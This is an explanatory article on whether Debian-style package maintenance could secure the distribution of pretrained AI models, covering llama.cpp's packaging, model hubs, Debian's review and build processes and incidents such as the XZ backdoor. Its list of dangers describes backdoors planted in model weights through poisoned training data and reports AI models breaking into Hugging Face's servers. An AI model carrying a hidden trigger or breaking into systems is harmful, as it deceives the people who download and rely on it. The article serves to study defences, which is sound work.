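# Can Debian-style package review secure the supply of pretrained AI models?

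## Software packages, pretrained models and where people get them

A Linux distribution collects programs from thousands of separate authors, adapts them to work together and delivers them to users as one system. Debian, which volunteers have run since 1993, is one of the oldest. Every program in Debian has a maintainer, a named person or team who takes the program from its original authors (the "upstream"), adapts it, uploads it and is responsible for it when something breaks. Pretrained AI models mostly reach people through websites such as Hugging Face, where anyone with an account can publish a model and nobody reviews it first. Whether Debian's arrangement could make the supply of models safer depends on what the maintainers and the rest of the project do, and on how much of that work is possible with a model, which is a file full of numbers.

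People already use the two routes together on ordinary computers. llama.cpp is a free program that runs language models on a user's own machine, and Debian carries it in its main archive. On 30 June 2026, Debian's *llama.cpp* tracker page listed the Debian Deep Learning Team as maintainer and Christian Kastner as uploader. It showed a version that had entered the "unstable" branch on 23 June and moved to "testing" three days later. The page also listed an open security flaw (a memory error with a published exploit) and a failed check for reproducible builds, which tests whether the same source produces a bit-for-bit identical file each time. But anyone can look up these problems and see who is responsible for fixing them.

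After installing the program, the user needs a model. Debian's *README.md* for llama.cpp includes upstream's instructions, which next give a one-line command that downloads a model, by default from Hugging Face. Debian's *llama-server* manual page says the command's `-hf` option accepts any account name and any model name. If the user does not specify a compression level, the program picks a common one or, if that is unavailable, the first file in the folder. Debian's notes for a related package, which lets Java programs use the same libraries, also follow `apt install` with a test on a model from Hugging Face. In all of these cases, Debian reviews the program but not the model.

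### Packages, distributions and registries

A package is a program or library as delivered by a distribution or registry, together with its metadata. In Debian, the metadata include the maintainer, a description, and a list of the other packages that this one needs. Debian splits llama.cpp into nine packages, and anyone who installs the main tools also gets the library `libllama0` from the same archive. The dependency lists include no model, although llama.cpp can do very little without one, so the dependencies that Debian maintains do not cover the model the user wants to run.

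Uploads carry people's names too. According to Debian's *News for package llama.cpp* page, Mathieu Baudier prepared the version of 18 August 2026 and Kastner signed it. Other distributions can build on this work. Ubuntu's *Source Package* page for llama.cpp lists the Debian team as the original maintainers.

Registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript) also deliver packages, but developers upload their work directly, with no maintainer in between. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) observe in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* that model hubs imitate npm and PyPI. Some of a hub's weaknesses are common to any open registry, and distributions such as Debian have decades of practice in avoiding them. Others come from the weights, and experience with ordinary software may help much less with those.

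### What a pretrained model consists of

A pretrained model is a neural network that someone else has already trained. A neural network is a fixed set of calculations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network does well on the training data. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights that a program can load and run. In late October 2026, the trending entries on Hugging Face's *Models* page ranged from about 2 billion to 763 billion weights.

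Training at that scale is expensive, so people reuse existing models. Most of the twelve practitioners Jiang and colleagues interviewed fine-tuned a model from a hub, meaning they trained it a little further on their own data. Another common step is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller machine. Both steps produce a derived model, which its maker may also upload.

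On a hub the checkpoint sits in a model repository. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes this as a version-controlled folder based on Git, the tool with which programmers track changes to source code. Besides the weights, the repository of a language model typically holds:

- a configuration file, which records the architecture (how many layers, how large) so that a program can assemble the network around the weights;
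- a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces that the network takes as input;
- a chat template, a small script that arranges the instructions and the conversation so far into a single text, with markers for whose turn it is;
- a model card, which is the documentation;
- sometimes Python code, usually because the standard libraries do not yet support the architecture.

A reviewer can read all of these the way a Debian maintainer reads source code, and should, because small files can have large effects. For instance, llama-server takes the chat template from the model's own metadata unless the user supplies another, so by default whoever made the file decides how the user's words reach the network. (The version in Debian in December 2025 accepted only commonly used templates unless the user switched on a fuller template engine.) The weights, however, are billions of numbers that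 nobody wrote by hand, and a reviewer can't learn anything about what the model will do by reading them one after another.

Most repositories also lack the material needed to recreate the weights, so for most models "open" means only that anyone may download them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

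Three file formats matter here. Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects, and many older checkpoints use it. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call arbitrary functions, so loading the file can amount to running a program. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed as a safer replacement, holds only the raw numbers and a header with their names, types and shapes. GGUF is the format that llama.cpp requires. According to Debian's package description, it is a binary format for fast loading, and people convert models to it from other frameworks. A single GGUF file usually contains the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template.

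The person or group that converts a model is often not its upstream developer. On the trending list of October 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek's own release of its V4.1 Flash model had about 117,000 downloads, while a GGUF conversion by the account ISTA-DASLab had 1.38 million. Google's instructions for running its Gemma 4 model with llama.cpp point to a conversion under ggml-org, the account of llama.cpp's developers. These conversions may well be excellent, but the accounts do one part of a Debian maintainer's job, adapting upstream's work to a particular system. The rest of Debian's arrangement is missing, and the hub does not require a second person to check the result before release.

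### Open, gated and commercial hubs

Some model hubs review models before publishing them. In *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022) searched the web for hubs, found eight, and sorted them by who may contribute. Anyone may contribute to an open hub, which checks neither the uploader nor the model beforehand. Outsiders may also submit models to a gated hub, but its staff check each model against the hub's criteria before accepting it. They do not vet the person submitting it. A commercial hub accepts models only from its own staff.

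| Hub | Type | Models in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | open | 60,904 |
| TensorFlow Hub | gated | 1,273 |
| Model Zoo | gated | 1,211 |
| PyTorch Hub | gated | 48 |
| ONNX Model Zoo | gated | 11 |
| Modelhub | gated | 6 |
| NVIDIA NGC | commercial | 450 |
| MATLAB Model Hub | commercial | 60 |

The one open hub held about twenty times as many models as the other seven together. Jiang and colleagues compare the choice between gated and open hubs to the one between Apple's gated app store and Android's open one, since gating keeps out many risks but also many contributors. It is hard to tell from this survey how much safer the gated hubs were, because the researchers could not study the security practices of gated and commercial hubs from outside. They inferred the benefit from the smaller number of people with access. Staff review at a gated hub is the closest thing on the list to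 Debian's process, but it is only an entry check. A hub can approve a model without building it from source or committing to fix it later.

The open hub, run by the company Hugging Face, has grown rapidly since then. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reported more than 3 million models and more than 18 million users when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion. By late October, Hugging Face's counter stood at 3,192,960 models, roughly fifty times the figure in the 2022 survey. The hub is also no longer the only one, and llama.cpp's instructions offer ModelScope, a Chinese hub, as an alternative source. Hugging Face lists malware scanning, signed changes and access controls among its security features. These help, but none of them puts a reviewer between the uploader and the public.

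### Five dangers

Debian's methods should be tested separately against five dangers posed by untrusted models, because a remedy for one can be useless against another. The dangers differ mainly in who has to be dishonest for the harm to happen.

The most familiar threat is malicious code. Someone puts a harmful program in the repository, either in a pickle file or in the accompanying Python code, and it runs on the user's computer when the model loads. The model itself may still work perfectly. In their 2022 survey, Jiang and colleagues pointed to a demonstration on Hugging Face that executed arbitrary code on loading, with no warning to the user. They also describe a variant called EvilModel, in which an attacker hides the bytes of a malicious program among the weights. This is still a code problem, because something has to extract those bytes and run them.

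Impersonation also requires a dishonest publisher, but here the publisher lies about who they are. A user who wants a well-known laboratory's model gets a stranger's instead, perhaps because the stranger registered a name one typo away from the real one (typosquatting). Hugging Face gives a badge to organisations that prove they control their web domain, but the badge is optional, and in 2022 many organisations had not applied for it. Converted models make impersonation harder to spot, because a user looking for a GGUF file already expects to find it under an unfamiliar name.

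In a tampering attack, an honest publisher uploads a file under the right name, and someone changes it before it is downloaded. Jiang and colleagues describe a rogue employee, or anyone else with access to a hub's servers, who swaps one checkpoint for another. They found that many open hubs did not properly verify checksums, short fingerprints of a file that would expose the swap. The servers are a real target. Stan (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO* that American AI models had broken into Hugging Face. A break-in need not affect any checkpoint, but an intruder who could write to the storage could make the same swap as the rogue employee. Cryptographic signatures are a good defense against tampering, but they don't protect users from a publisher who signs a bad file.

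Hidden behaviour in the weights can pass every check described so far. The file is exactly what the publisher uploaded, it contains no code, and the model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, called the trigger. Researchers call this a backdoor, and they have built some that still work after a user fine-tunes the model. An attacker can plant one without the publisher's knowledge by corrupting the training data. Users also can't count on noticing when a model departs from its documentation. Jiang and colleagues audited 239 models on Hugging Face and found performance claims they could test in only 148. They could not reproduce the stated results for many of those, and some were off by more than five percentage points of accuracy, including models from major technology companies. Sloppy documentation probably explains most of these problems, but they are common enough that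 a tampered or backdoored model would not stand out.

The last danger is a flaw that is difficult or impossible to repair, which can arise without an attacker. For example, someone may discover after release that a model leaks private data or gives dangerous answers to some class of question. A maintainer can fix a fault in a program such as llama.cpp by changing the faulty lines and shipping a new version, but a model's weights have no equivalent lines to change. Jiang and colleagues note that the cost of training makes regular updates hard, and that it is difficult even to tell how much has changed between two versions of a model. Upstream developers can sometimes train the fault away, but a corrected checkpoint doesn't fix the models that other people have already derived from the old one, and many of those have no maintainer responsible for replacing them.

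## How a package gets into Debian

llama.cpp's developers publish their code on GitHub, and a Debian user gets it by typing `apt install`. In between, a maintainer adapts the source and signs it, someone else may check the licences, Debian's servers compile it, and a program decides when it is ready for wider use. Each step guards against a different problem, and none of them is a full security audit.

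### Who may upload

Anyone may prepare a Debian package, but only people with a cryptographic key in Debian's keyring can upload one to the archive. The key's owner signs with the private half, and anyone can check the signature with the public half. Debian has two grades of uploader. A Debian Maintainer may upload only packages that a Debian Developer has entrusted to them, while a Debian Developer with upload rights may upload any package, including other people's. A package's maintainer, with a lowercase "m", may hold either grade or neither. *New Debian Developers and Maintainers (September and October 2026)* (Giraud, 2026) lists seven new Developers and eight new Maintainers.

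Becoming a Debian Developer can take years. In *Hello (again) Debian!*, Lind (2026) describes becoming a Maintainer in August 2022 and an uploading Developer in November 2026, after building up a varied enough set of packages to feel confident about applying. Lind had first considered it in 1998, but needed someone to endorse Lind's key, which ties the key to a real person. Endorsements were hard to get when travel was difficult and video calls were rare. Applicants also have to show that they know Debian's rules and can make a decent package. These checks don't reveal a person's intentions, so a patient attacker could pass them, much as one earned the trust of the upstream project XZ Utils.

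People without upload rights need a sponsor, a Debian Developer who checks their work and signs it. Every upload, sponsored or not, can be traced to a particular person. An open model hub could require the same traceability, since it doesn't depend on understanding neural networks.

A package's listed maintainer may no longer be active, though. In *Bits from the Debian Project Leader February 4*, Tille (2026) warned that volunteers often drift away without telling anyone, leaving bugs unattended and security-relevant accounts without oversight. When Tille contacted the maintainers of packages that had seen no activity for many years, the most common result was no reply. Debian's team for missing maintainers had proposed that anyone inactive for six months get an automatic email every month for another six months, then one personal message. If that also failed, Debian would declare the person's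 packages ownerless and consider removing the account. In February 2026, Tille could not tell how much of this was in place.

### Adapting and signing the source

The maintainer starts with the upstream source code and adds a folder called `debian`. This folder holds the build instructions, the dependencies, a changelog, a file of copyright notices and licences, and any patches. Sometimes the maintainer has to remove files that Debian's rules don't allow, and `+dfsg` in the version number shows that such files were removed. Maintainers may use AI for this work, because Debian's developers voted in August 2026 to allow AI-assisted contributions and to encourage disclosure without requiring it, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*.

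Debian has no rule requiring maintainers to read every line of upstream's code. A careful maintainer reads the changes between versions, but a hurried one may only check that the new version compiles and runs. A dishonest maintainer could also use repackaging to add something that upstream never wrote. In March 2026, Lucas Nussbaum announced debaudit, a service that looks for such differences. According to a Reproducible Builds report that longform.social reposted, it checks whether the source package is faithful to upstream's code before anyone builds it.

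To upload, the maintainer lists every file with its checksum, signs the list and sends everything to Debian's archive server. The server checks that the signature matches a key in the keyring, that the signer may upload this package, and that every file matches its checksum. These checks show who sent the files and that nobody altered them on the way, but the contents could still be broken or malicious.

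### The NEW queue

One source package can produce several binary packages, the compiled files that users install. If the archive already has every package name in an upload, the upload goes straight to "unstable", the branch where development happens. If any name is new, the whole upload waits in a queue called NEW until a person has reviewed it. This happens when a program is new to Debian, and also when a maintainer splits an extra binary package off from an existing source. A new version under the old names skips the queue, however much of the code has changed. So a package may get one review from outside its team when it enters Debian and then none for years.

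The review is mainly about licences and policy. According to Debian's *The DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team*, the reviewers' main responsibility is to confirm that packages comply with the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), which require, among other things, that a program come with its source code and that anyone may modify and redistribute it. (Whether a model's training data counts as its source is disputed.) Reviewers also look for legal risks and gross packaging defects, and they expect the maintainer to have dealt with release-critical bugs, which are serious enough to keep a package out of a release.

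The listed checks do not include a search for malicious code. The old review team went through files by hand, which Tille (2025), in *Package Acceptance in Debian*, named as one cause of delay. A reviewer reading closely for copyright notices may well spot a suspicious file, such as a compiled program with no source, but this is a side effect of the licence check and can't be relied on.

The FTP Master team used to both run the archive and review the queue. According to Tille, too few people were doing this work, which made the process unpredictable and opaque. On 26 October 2025, as project leader, he revoked the team's mandate and split its work between two teams. The Archive Operations Team would run the servers and their software, and the DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team (the "DFSG Team") would decide which packages could enter the archive.

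The handover was disorganized. Tille initially appointed former FTP Masters to the DFSG Team. One of them, Burchardt (2025), replied that this was "not intended to be a serious delegation" and asked to leave the team. In January 2026, another former FTP Master, Jaspert (2026), had to withdraw a statement that the old mandate was still in force. thh, who followed the argument on the mailing list from outside the project, thought it looked "a bit like a mess".

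That month, Tille appointed five other developers. Debian's *New delegation for DFSG, Licensing & New Packages Team* (2026) gives them authority to interpret the DFSG for the archive, to include or remove packages on those grounds, and to accept or reject packages in NEW. The draft in Debian's *Bits from the DPL* (2025) had listed only everyday tasks, and a developer had objected that it should state the team's powers. Under the final text, the team should also avoid adding requirements without feedback from the Debian community. The reviewers could reject a submitted model over its licence, but they would probably need wider agreement to require a test for backdoors.

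The new team works more openly than the old one. A 2002 arrangement for distributing cryptographic software required packages in NEW to stay on a single server, and Tille complained on Debian's blog that reviewers had to log in to that machine to see them. The DFSG Team now has a public dashboard, which its member Reinhard Tartler announced in LWN's *Debian DFSG Team announces new dashboard and queue processes* (2026). On the dashboard site, the team promises to cite a specific guideline, licence conflict or policy violation for every rejection. In return, it asks maintainers to run licence scanners before uploading. A maintainer who disagrees with a rejection can reply with evidence, take the matter to a public mailing list and, as a last resort, go to the project leader.

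Experience doesn't guarantee acceptance. One list of returning packages on Debian's dashboard included an upload by Thorsten Alteholz, a former FTP Master. Mechtilde Stehmann, a member of the new team, had rejected an earlier version.

### The review of llama.cpp on 31 July 2026

llama.cpp was already in Debian when Christian Kastner uploaded a new version on the morning of 31 July 2026. It went to NEW because of a small reorganisation. Kastner had moved the files that let llama.cpp run as a background service into a package of their own, `llama.cpp-services`, so that people who only wanted the command-line tools would not have to install as much. The changelog's only other entry was a missing copyright notice for Intel. Had Kastner left the service files where they were, the same code could have entered the archive with no review at all.

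Debian's *llama.cpp 10192+dfsg-2~exp1* (2026), the public page for the review, shows that Kastner uploaded both the source and the compiled packages to "experimental", a side branch for work not ready for unstable. Andrew McMillan of the DFSG Team reviewed the upload and accepted it about three hours after it arrived, without leaving a comment. By contrast, Debian's *debsbom 0.6.2-1* (2026) covers a program's first release in Debian, so the reviewer had no previously accepted version to go by.

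Most of the llama.cpp page is the copyright file, and it shows how much of the work the maintainers had done beforehand. They had gone through the source and recorded the authors and licence of each part, down to small libraries for audio and web traffic that upstream had copied in from elsewhere. They had even noted three files in which the word "copyright" appears without being a copyright claim. And they had removed quite a lot:

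- most of the bundled copy of ggml, the library that does the calculations, to avoid repeating its copyright statements (Debian's llama.cpp relies on a separate ggml);
- some ready-built files for the web interface and for Android;
- libraries for the web interface, because Debian does not build that interface;
- the whole `models` folder.

The maintainers explained the last removal as a matter of DFSG compliance. They wrote that some of the model-related files came "from external sources, such as huggingface data", and did not report anything dangerous in them. Upstream has mostly used this folder for small test files, such as tokenizer vocabularies and chat templates, so the maintainers were not dealing with a full set of weights. The files were a problem under Debian's rules because they derived from somebody else's data, and leaving them out was easier than establishing where each one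 came from and on what terms.

So the engine entered the archive without the models. The review gave Debian's users a well-documented program with clear licences, but it did not test whether the server is safe to expose to a network.

### From the build machines to a stable release

Malware on a maintainer's computer could alter packages compiled there, even if the maintainer is honest. Debian therefore has its own build machines, called buildds. For each type of processor, a buildd takes the signed source, installs the declared dependencies in a clean environment and compiles the package. It also writes a `.buildinfo` file recording the exact versions of everything it used.

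Uploads to NEW are an exception, since they include compiled packages for the reviewer to look at, as Kastner's did. But only packages from the buildds may move from unstable to "testing", the branch that will become the next release, as Gevers (2026) confirmed in *bits from the release team*. After a package passes NEW, its maintainer normally uploads the source again so that the buildds can compile it.

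A program then decides when the package may move to testing. It usually waits two to ten days so that users of unstable can report problems. It also checks that the package has no new release-critical bugs, that its dependencies are available in testing, and that automated tests of other packages still pass. If a package gets stuck, Gevers holds its uploader responsible for fixing the problem, even when the cause is another package that needs updating. These checks are good at finding software that doesn't work, but a malicious program that works properly could pass all of them.

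About every two years, the release team stops accepting major changes to testing, volunteers fix the remaining serious bugs, and the result becomes the new "stable" release. The current stable release is Debian 13 ("trixie"), and Borisov expects Debian 14 ("forky") in mid-2027 (*Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*). Apart from fixes, packages in stable mostly keep the same version for the life of the release. Most users therefore get code that other people have been running for months, and a good deal of Debian's safety probably comes from this delay.

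### Reproducible builds

The buildds protect users from a compromised laptop, but an attacker who compromised a buildd could add malicious code to the compiled program without changing the source. Reproducible builds make this attack detectable because anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can repeat the build, as Levsen (2026) explains in *reproduce.debian.net*. If an independent rebuild matches Debian's package exactly, either the package came from that source or somebody compromised both builds in the same way.

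Many programs fail this test for harmless reasons. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* mentions the time of compilation, which some builds write into the program, and the order in which the computer listed the files. Developers still have to remove these differences, one at a time, because an attacker's change could otherwise go unnoticed among them.

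Since 9 May 2026, Debian's migration software has blocked new packages that fail the rebuild from entering testing, along with updates that break the reproducibility of a package already there. Packages that were already failing in testing may stay for now, and Debian does not yet treat their failure as a release-critical bug. Gevers also invited maintainers to request exceptions for problems they can't fix. Debian's formal policy still only recommends reproducibility, as it has since 2017. In slides from May, Levsen suggested that the policy could make it compulsory in 2026 or 2027, but by July had changed the dates to "202?".

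llama.cpp itself moved to testing in June despite its failed reproducibility check. It may have been one of the packages that were failing before the rule began. Or the failure may have come from a different test, because Debian has two public dashboards for reproducibility and they measure different things.

The dashboard at reproduce.debian.net concerns the files that Debian actually distributes. Its software reads the `.buildinfo` file, installs the same versions of the same tools, repeats the build and compares the result with the package in the archive. The migration rule relies on this dashboard. Levsen gave these figures for May 2026:

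| Part of the archive | Reproduced | Source packages that failed |
|---|---|---|
| forky, packages for any processor | 98.3% | 419 |
| forky, ordinary PCs (amd64) | 97.2% | 512 |
| trixie, ordinary PCs | 95.6% | 803 |
| trixie security updates, ordinary PCs | 82.7% | 15 |

(Borisov reported over 98% for "all architectures", apparently misreading "all", Debian's label for packages that run on any processor.)

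The older dashboard, at tests.reproducible-builds.org, shows the results of a stress test that deliberately varies build conditions to find anything that could change the result, including things that never vary on Debian's own machines. In mid-2026, Reproducible Builds reported there that 95.4% of forky's packages for ordinary PCs had passed. Another 3.3% had compiled but come out different, and 0.9% had not compiled at all. Developers can use this test to find fragile builds. Gevers conceded that some people call the other test "easy", but argued that it checks what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the programs they are running.

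Users can check their own computers with a small tool called `debian-repro-status`. In an example from Levsen, who presents the project's results, it found that 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. The assurance is stronger when several unconnected people do the rebuilding. Levsen asked the audience whether they wanted to rely on one person alone. Five or six groups were running the rebuilding software for Debian at the time.

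Even if every package built reproducibly, a large gap would remain, because reproducibility only shows that a program matches its source. Levsen points out that insecure software remains insecure when it builds reproducibly. The method also requires that the source be available and that repeating the build be affordable. llama.cpp easily meets both conditions, but few large models meet either.

### What apt verifies

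Debian distributes its packages through many mirrors, servers that other organisations run, and a user has no particular reason to trust the nearest one. apt, the program that installs packages, therefore checks them through a chain of checksums. Debian's archive software writes indexes that list the checksum of every package, then writes a short file with the checksums of the indexes and signs it with the archive's key. Every Debian system comes with the public half of that key. apt verifies the signature on the short file, then uses that file to check the index and the index to check the package. If a mirror changes a single bit of a package, the checksums no longer match and apt refuses to install it.

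The signature that apt checks is the archive's. The maintainer's signature is checked only at upload, so users trust Debian as an organisation to have handled everything in between, and anyone who stole the archive's key could sign a false index. The chain protects very effectively against tampering on a mirror, but a faulty package passes the same checks as a sound one. The method doesn't depend on what the files contain, so it would also work for model weights.

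### Security updates

When someone finds a security flaw in a package in stable, Debian usually keeps the old version and repairs only the faulty part. The maintainer or a member of Debian's security team adapts upstream's fix to the older code, which can be hard if the program has changed a lot since. The security team checks the result, publishes it in a separate archive with its own signed index, and issues an advisory. On a standard installation, apt also checks that archive, so the user gets the repair through the ordinary update command.

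These fixes skip unstable and testing, because leaving a known hole open for a week would usually be riskier than a hasty patch. They are also not covered by the May 2026 rule, which applies only to packages entering testing. That may partly explain why security updates have the lowest share in Levsen's figures above, although the group has fewer than a hundred source packages, so 15 failures were enough to lower its share.

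## What distribution review has caught and what it has missed

Debian's package review is unlikely to protect models better than it protects ordinary programs, because maintainers can at least read a program's source code. Its record with programs looks good next to that of open registries such as npm, but the two are hard to compare fairly because security companies constantly scan the registries and publish totals of the malware they find. *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (Vu, Dunlap et al., 2024) found that most distributions do no such scanning. Their record therefore leaves out any malware that nobody happened to notice.

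### Malware in the open registries

Counts of malicious packages in registries vary widely. The security company Sonatype counted 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Another company, ReversingLabs, found more than 10,000, 90% of them on npm, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). Bulk publishing may explain part of the gap. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* mentions one account that published over 150,000 malicious packages in days, which would be a third of Sonatype's total. (The 9.8 trillion downloads that SC Media attributes to malicious packages is actually the total for all packages on four large registries.) By May 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm and only 12 on PyPI. The difference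 probably reflects where AWS looked more than how safe PyPI is.

The totals are also a poor guide to harm, because many malicious packages are decoys that work only if someone picks the wrong name. ThaiCERT's *Over 800 Malicious npm Packages Found Distributing Cross-Platform Malware* (August 2026) described a campaign of nearly 800 npm packages with AI-generated descriptions and names resembling those of popular packages. A distribution avoids this kind of attack with almost no extra work, because nothing enters Debian until a maintainer decides it is worth packaging, and few maintainers would choose a misspelled copy of a program that Debian already has.

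Hijacked packages are more dangerous because people already rely on them. The Shai-hulud attack compromised over 1,000 npm packages in two waves and was part of a campaign that exposed an estimated 25,000 code repositories on GitHub. In March 2026, someone took over an npm account and published malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript library. These versions installed a program that gave the attacker remote access to the victim's computer (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*).

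### Arch Linux's two repositories

Arch Linux allows a closer comparison because its users commonly install software both from the official repositories, which the project maintains, and from the Arch User Repository (AUR), which holds build scripts contributed by users. Until June 2026, someone with a brand-new account could adopt an "orphaned" AUR package, one without a maintainer.

Between 9 and 17 June 2026, attackers adopted more than 1,900 orphaned Arch Linux packages and altered them to install a program that steals passwords and keys, according to Coughlan (2026), in *Atomic Arch*. (The Next Web's *Attackers hijacked over 1,500 Arch Linux packages to steal developers' secrets* gives an earlier count.) Other packages still in use depended on these, so users could install a compromised package without choosing it. Maintainers spent several days chasing newly compromised packages, and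 the project turned off registration for new users, according to LWN's *AURpocalypse now*. As far as anyone could tell, the attack never reached the official repositories.

The same method had appeared eight years earlier, when a user reportedly added a malicious script to an orphaned package for reading PDF files (Corbet, 2018, *Malware found in the Arch Linux AUR repository*).

The comparison is imperfect because the attackers targeted abandoned packages, and the official repositories presumably have fewer of them. But both repositories serve the same people on the same operating system, and the attackers succeeded in the one where they could publish without anyone's approval, so they didn't need to fool a reviewer or steal a key. In Debian, a stranger who wanted to take over an orphaned package would need a sponsor to sign the uploads.

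Arch Linux urged AUR users in its notice *Active AUR malicious packages incident* to read every change to a build script before updating. A maintainer would otherwise do roughly the same check for them. Users of an open model hub are in much the same position as AUR users.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

One of the most serious attacks on Linux distributions came from a trusted upstream maintainer. In 2021 a GitHub user called JiaT75, or "Jia Tan", began contributing to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). The project was short of help. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) traces how JiaT75 became a maintainer by contributing steadily, taking part in code review, arguing in 2022 that the project needed more maintainers, and helping to move it to GitHub. Only eight of the recorded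 changes contained malicious code.

Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained a backdoor aimed at SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, described how it worked:

1. The attacker hid most of the malicious code in two compressed files that looked like test data, and put them in the project's public code repository.
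2. The release tarball, the bundle of source code that distributions download, also contained a line in a build script that was missing from the repository. It started a hidden script during the build.
3. The hidden script checked whether it was running on Linux on an ordinary PC processor, as part of a Debian or RPM package build. (RPM is the format that Fedora and Red Hat use.) If so, it added the malicious code to XZ's library, liblzma.
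4. When an SSH server started and loaded liblzma, the malicious code took the place of a function that the server uses to check login keys.

The last step worked only because Debian and several other distributions had patched their SSH server to work with systemd, which manages background services. SSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but systemd's library depends on it, so the maintainers' patch gave the attacker a way in that upstream's SSH server didn't have.

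Building from source didn't stop the XZ backdoor, because the source tarball contained the instructions for inserting it, and Debian's build machines followed them correctly. A signature on the tarball could only have confirmed that it came from an XZ maintainer, which was true. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) argues that reproducible builds could have exposed the attack, but repeating Debian's build from the same tarball would have reproduced the backdoor.

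A more careful maintainer might have noticed the extra line. One contributor to the Debian mailing lists (2024) routinely compared tarballs with the public repository, had assumed that other maintainers did too, and thought an automatic check might have kept the backdoor out of Debian. Another participant replied that the malicious code was already in the repository, and only the code for extracting it was missing. An attacker who expected the comparison could have put the extraction code there too and hoped that nobody would read it closely. The Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen examined the problem in the Optimized by Otto post *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, and the podcast Open Source Security (2025) introduced an interview about the problem by calling the attack nearly impossible to detect.

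A better defence may be to limit what a build can do. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating the stages of a build so that the compiling stage can't use test files. This would have kept the backdoor out of liblzma even if nobody had recognised the malicious code.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that SSH logins on machines running Debian unstable were using a lot of processor time, and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory mistakes. The attacker had tried to eliminate those errors in version 5.6.1. Freund at first suspected that someone had compromised Debian's package, and wrote to Debian's security team.

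Debian went back to the older code on 28 March, and Freund published the findings the next day. Debian's advisory, *xz-utils security update* (Bonaccorso, 2024), lists compromised packages in experimental, unstable and testing, the earliest uploaded on 1 February. Debian knew of no affected stable version.

Debian's short wait before a package enters testing didn't stop the backdoor, because no one noticed it in time. The long gap between releases protected stable users, but if the backdoor had stayed hidden until the next release, they would have received it along with everything else in testing.

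### Delay as a defence

Most attacks on registries are much shorter. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that William Woodruff examined ten of them and found that eight had a window of less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have protected most users. But even a few hours can be enough to do serious damage. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, were on npm for about four to five hours, and in that time the attackers stole passwords and keys from thousands of developers, according to *Dependency cooldowns*.

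Developers who use registries have started to copy the distributions' delay. Between September 2025 and February 2026, the installers pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm all added a "cooldown", a setting that lets users block any version younger than a chosen age. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, and found that 135 had adopted its cooldown by the end of April 2026. Most of those that set a general delay chose seven days. The researchers didn't measure how many attacks the cooldowns prevented. Dependabot has since made a three-day wait the default, with an exception for security updates.

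*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* makes the good objection that if everyone waits for someone else to install a new version first, the method only works because other people get hacked. It recommends a queue at the registry instead. During the wait, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify the project's maintainers, who in most attacks never authorised it. The main precedent is Debian's wait before packages enter its testing branch. Debian also depends on people trying new versions early, as Freund did, but those people have chosen to run a development branch.

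Waiting does much less to protect against honest mistakes. Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, points out that an unintended flaw can remain in a published package long after any cooldown has ended. Debian had already learned this from a flaw of its own.

### The OpenSSL flaw

In April 2006 a Debian user reported that Valgrind, the tool that later gave Freund a clue, was producing warnings about OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption. The maintainer, Kurt Roeckx, traced the warnings to two lines of code in OpenSSL's random number generator. He asked on an OpenSSL mailing list about removing both, while admitting to having "no idea what effect this really has". *Debian, OpenSSL, and a lack of cooperation* (Edge, 2008) quotes one reply from an address at the OpenSSL project: "If it helps with debugging, I'm in favor of removing them."

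Removing one line was harmless, but removing the other took away nearly all the randomness. The keys then depended on little more than the process ID, the number the operating system gives each running program. Linux usually had only about 32,000 of these numbers, so an attacker could work out the likely keys in advance.

The faulty package entered unstable on 17 September 2006 and went on to testing and stable. Debian announced the flaw almost 20 months later, on 13 May 2008, in Weimer's advisory *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (2008). Debian credited Luciano Bello with the discovery, but *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) recounts how someone else had noticed the problem nearly a year earlier and not reported it.

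Upstream review might have caught the mistake. Roeckx never submitted the change to OpenSSL as a patch, and Edge thought it very unlikely that the project would have accepted it. But OpenSSL's developers were hard to reach. Ben Laurie, a member of the core team, said Roeckx had used the wrong mailing list, although OpenSSL's website described it as the place to discuss development. Laurie's preferred address didn't appear in the documentation.

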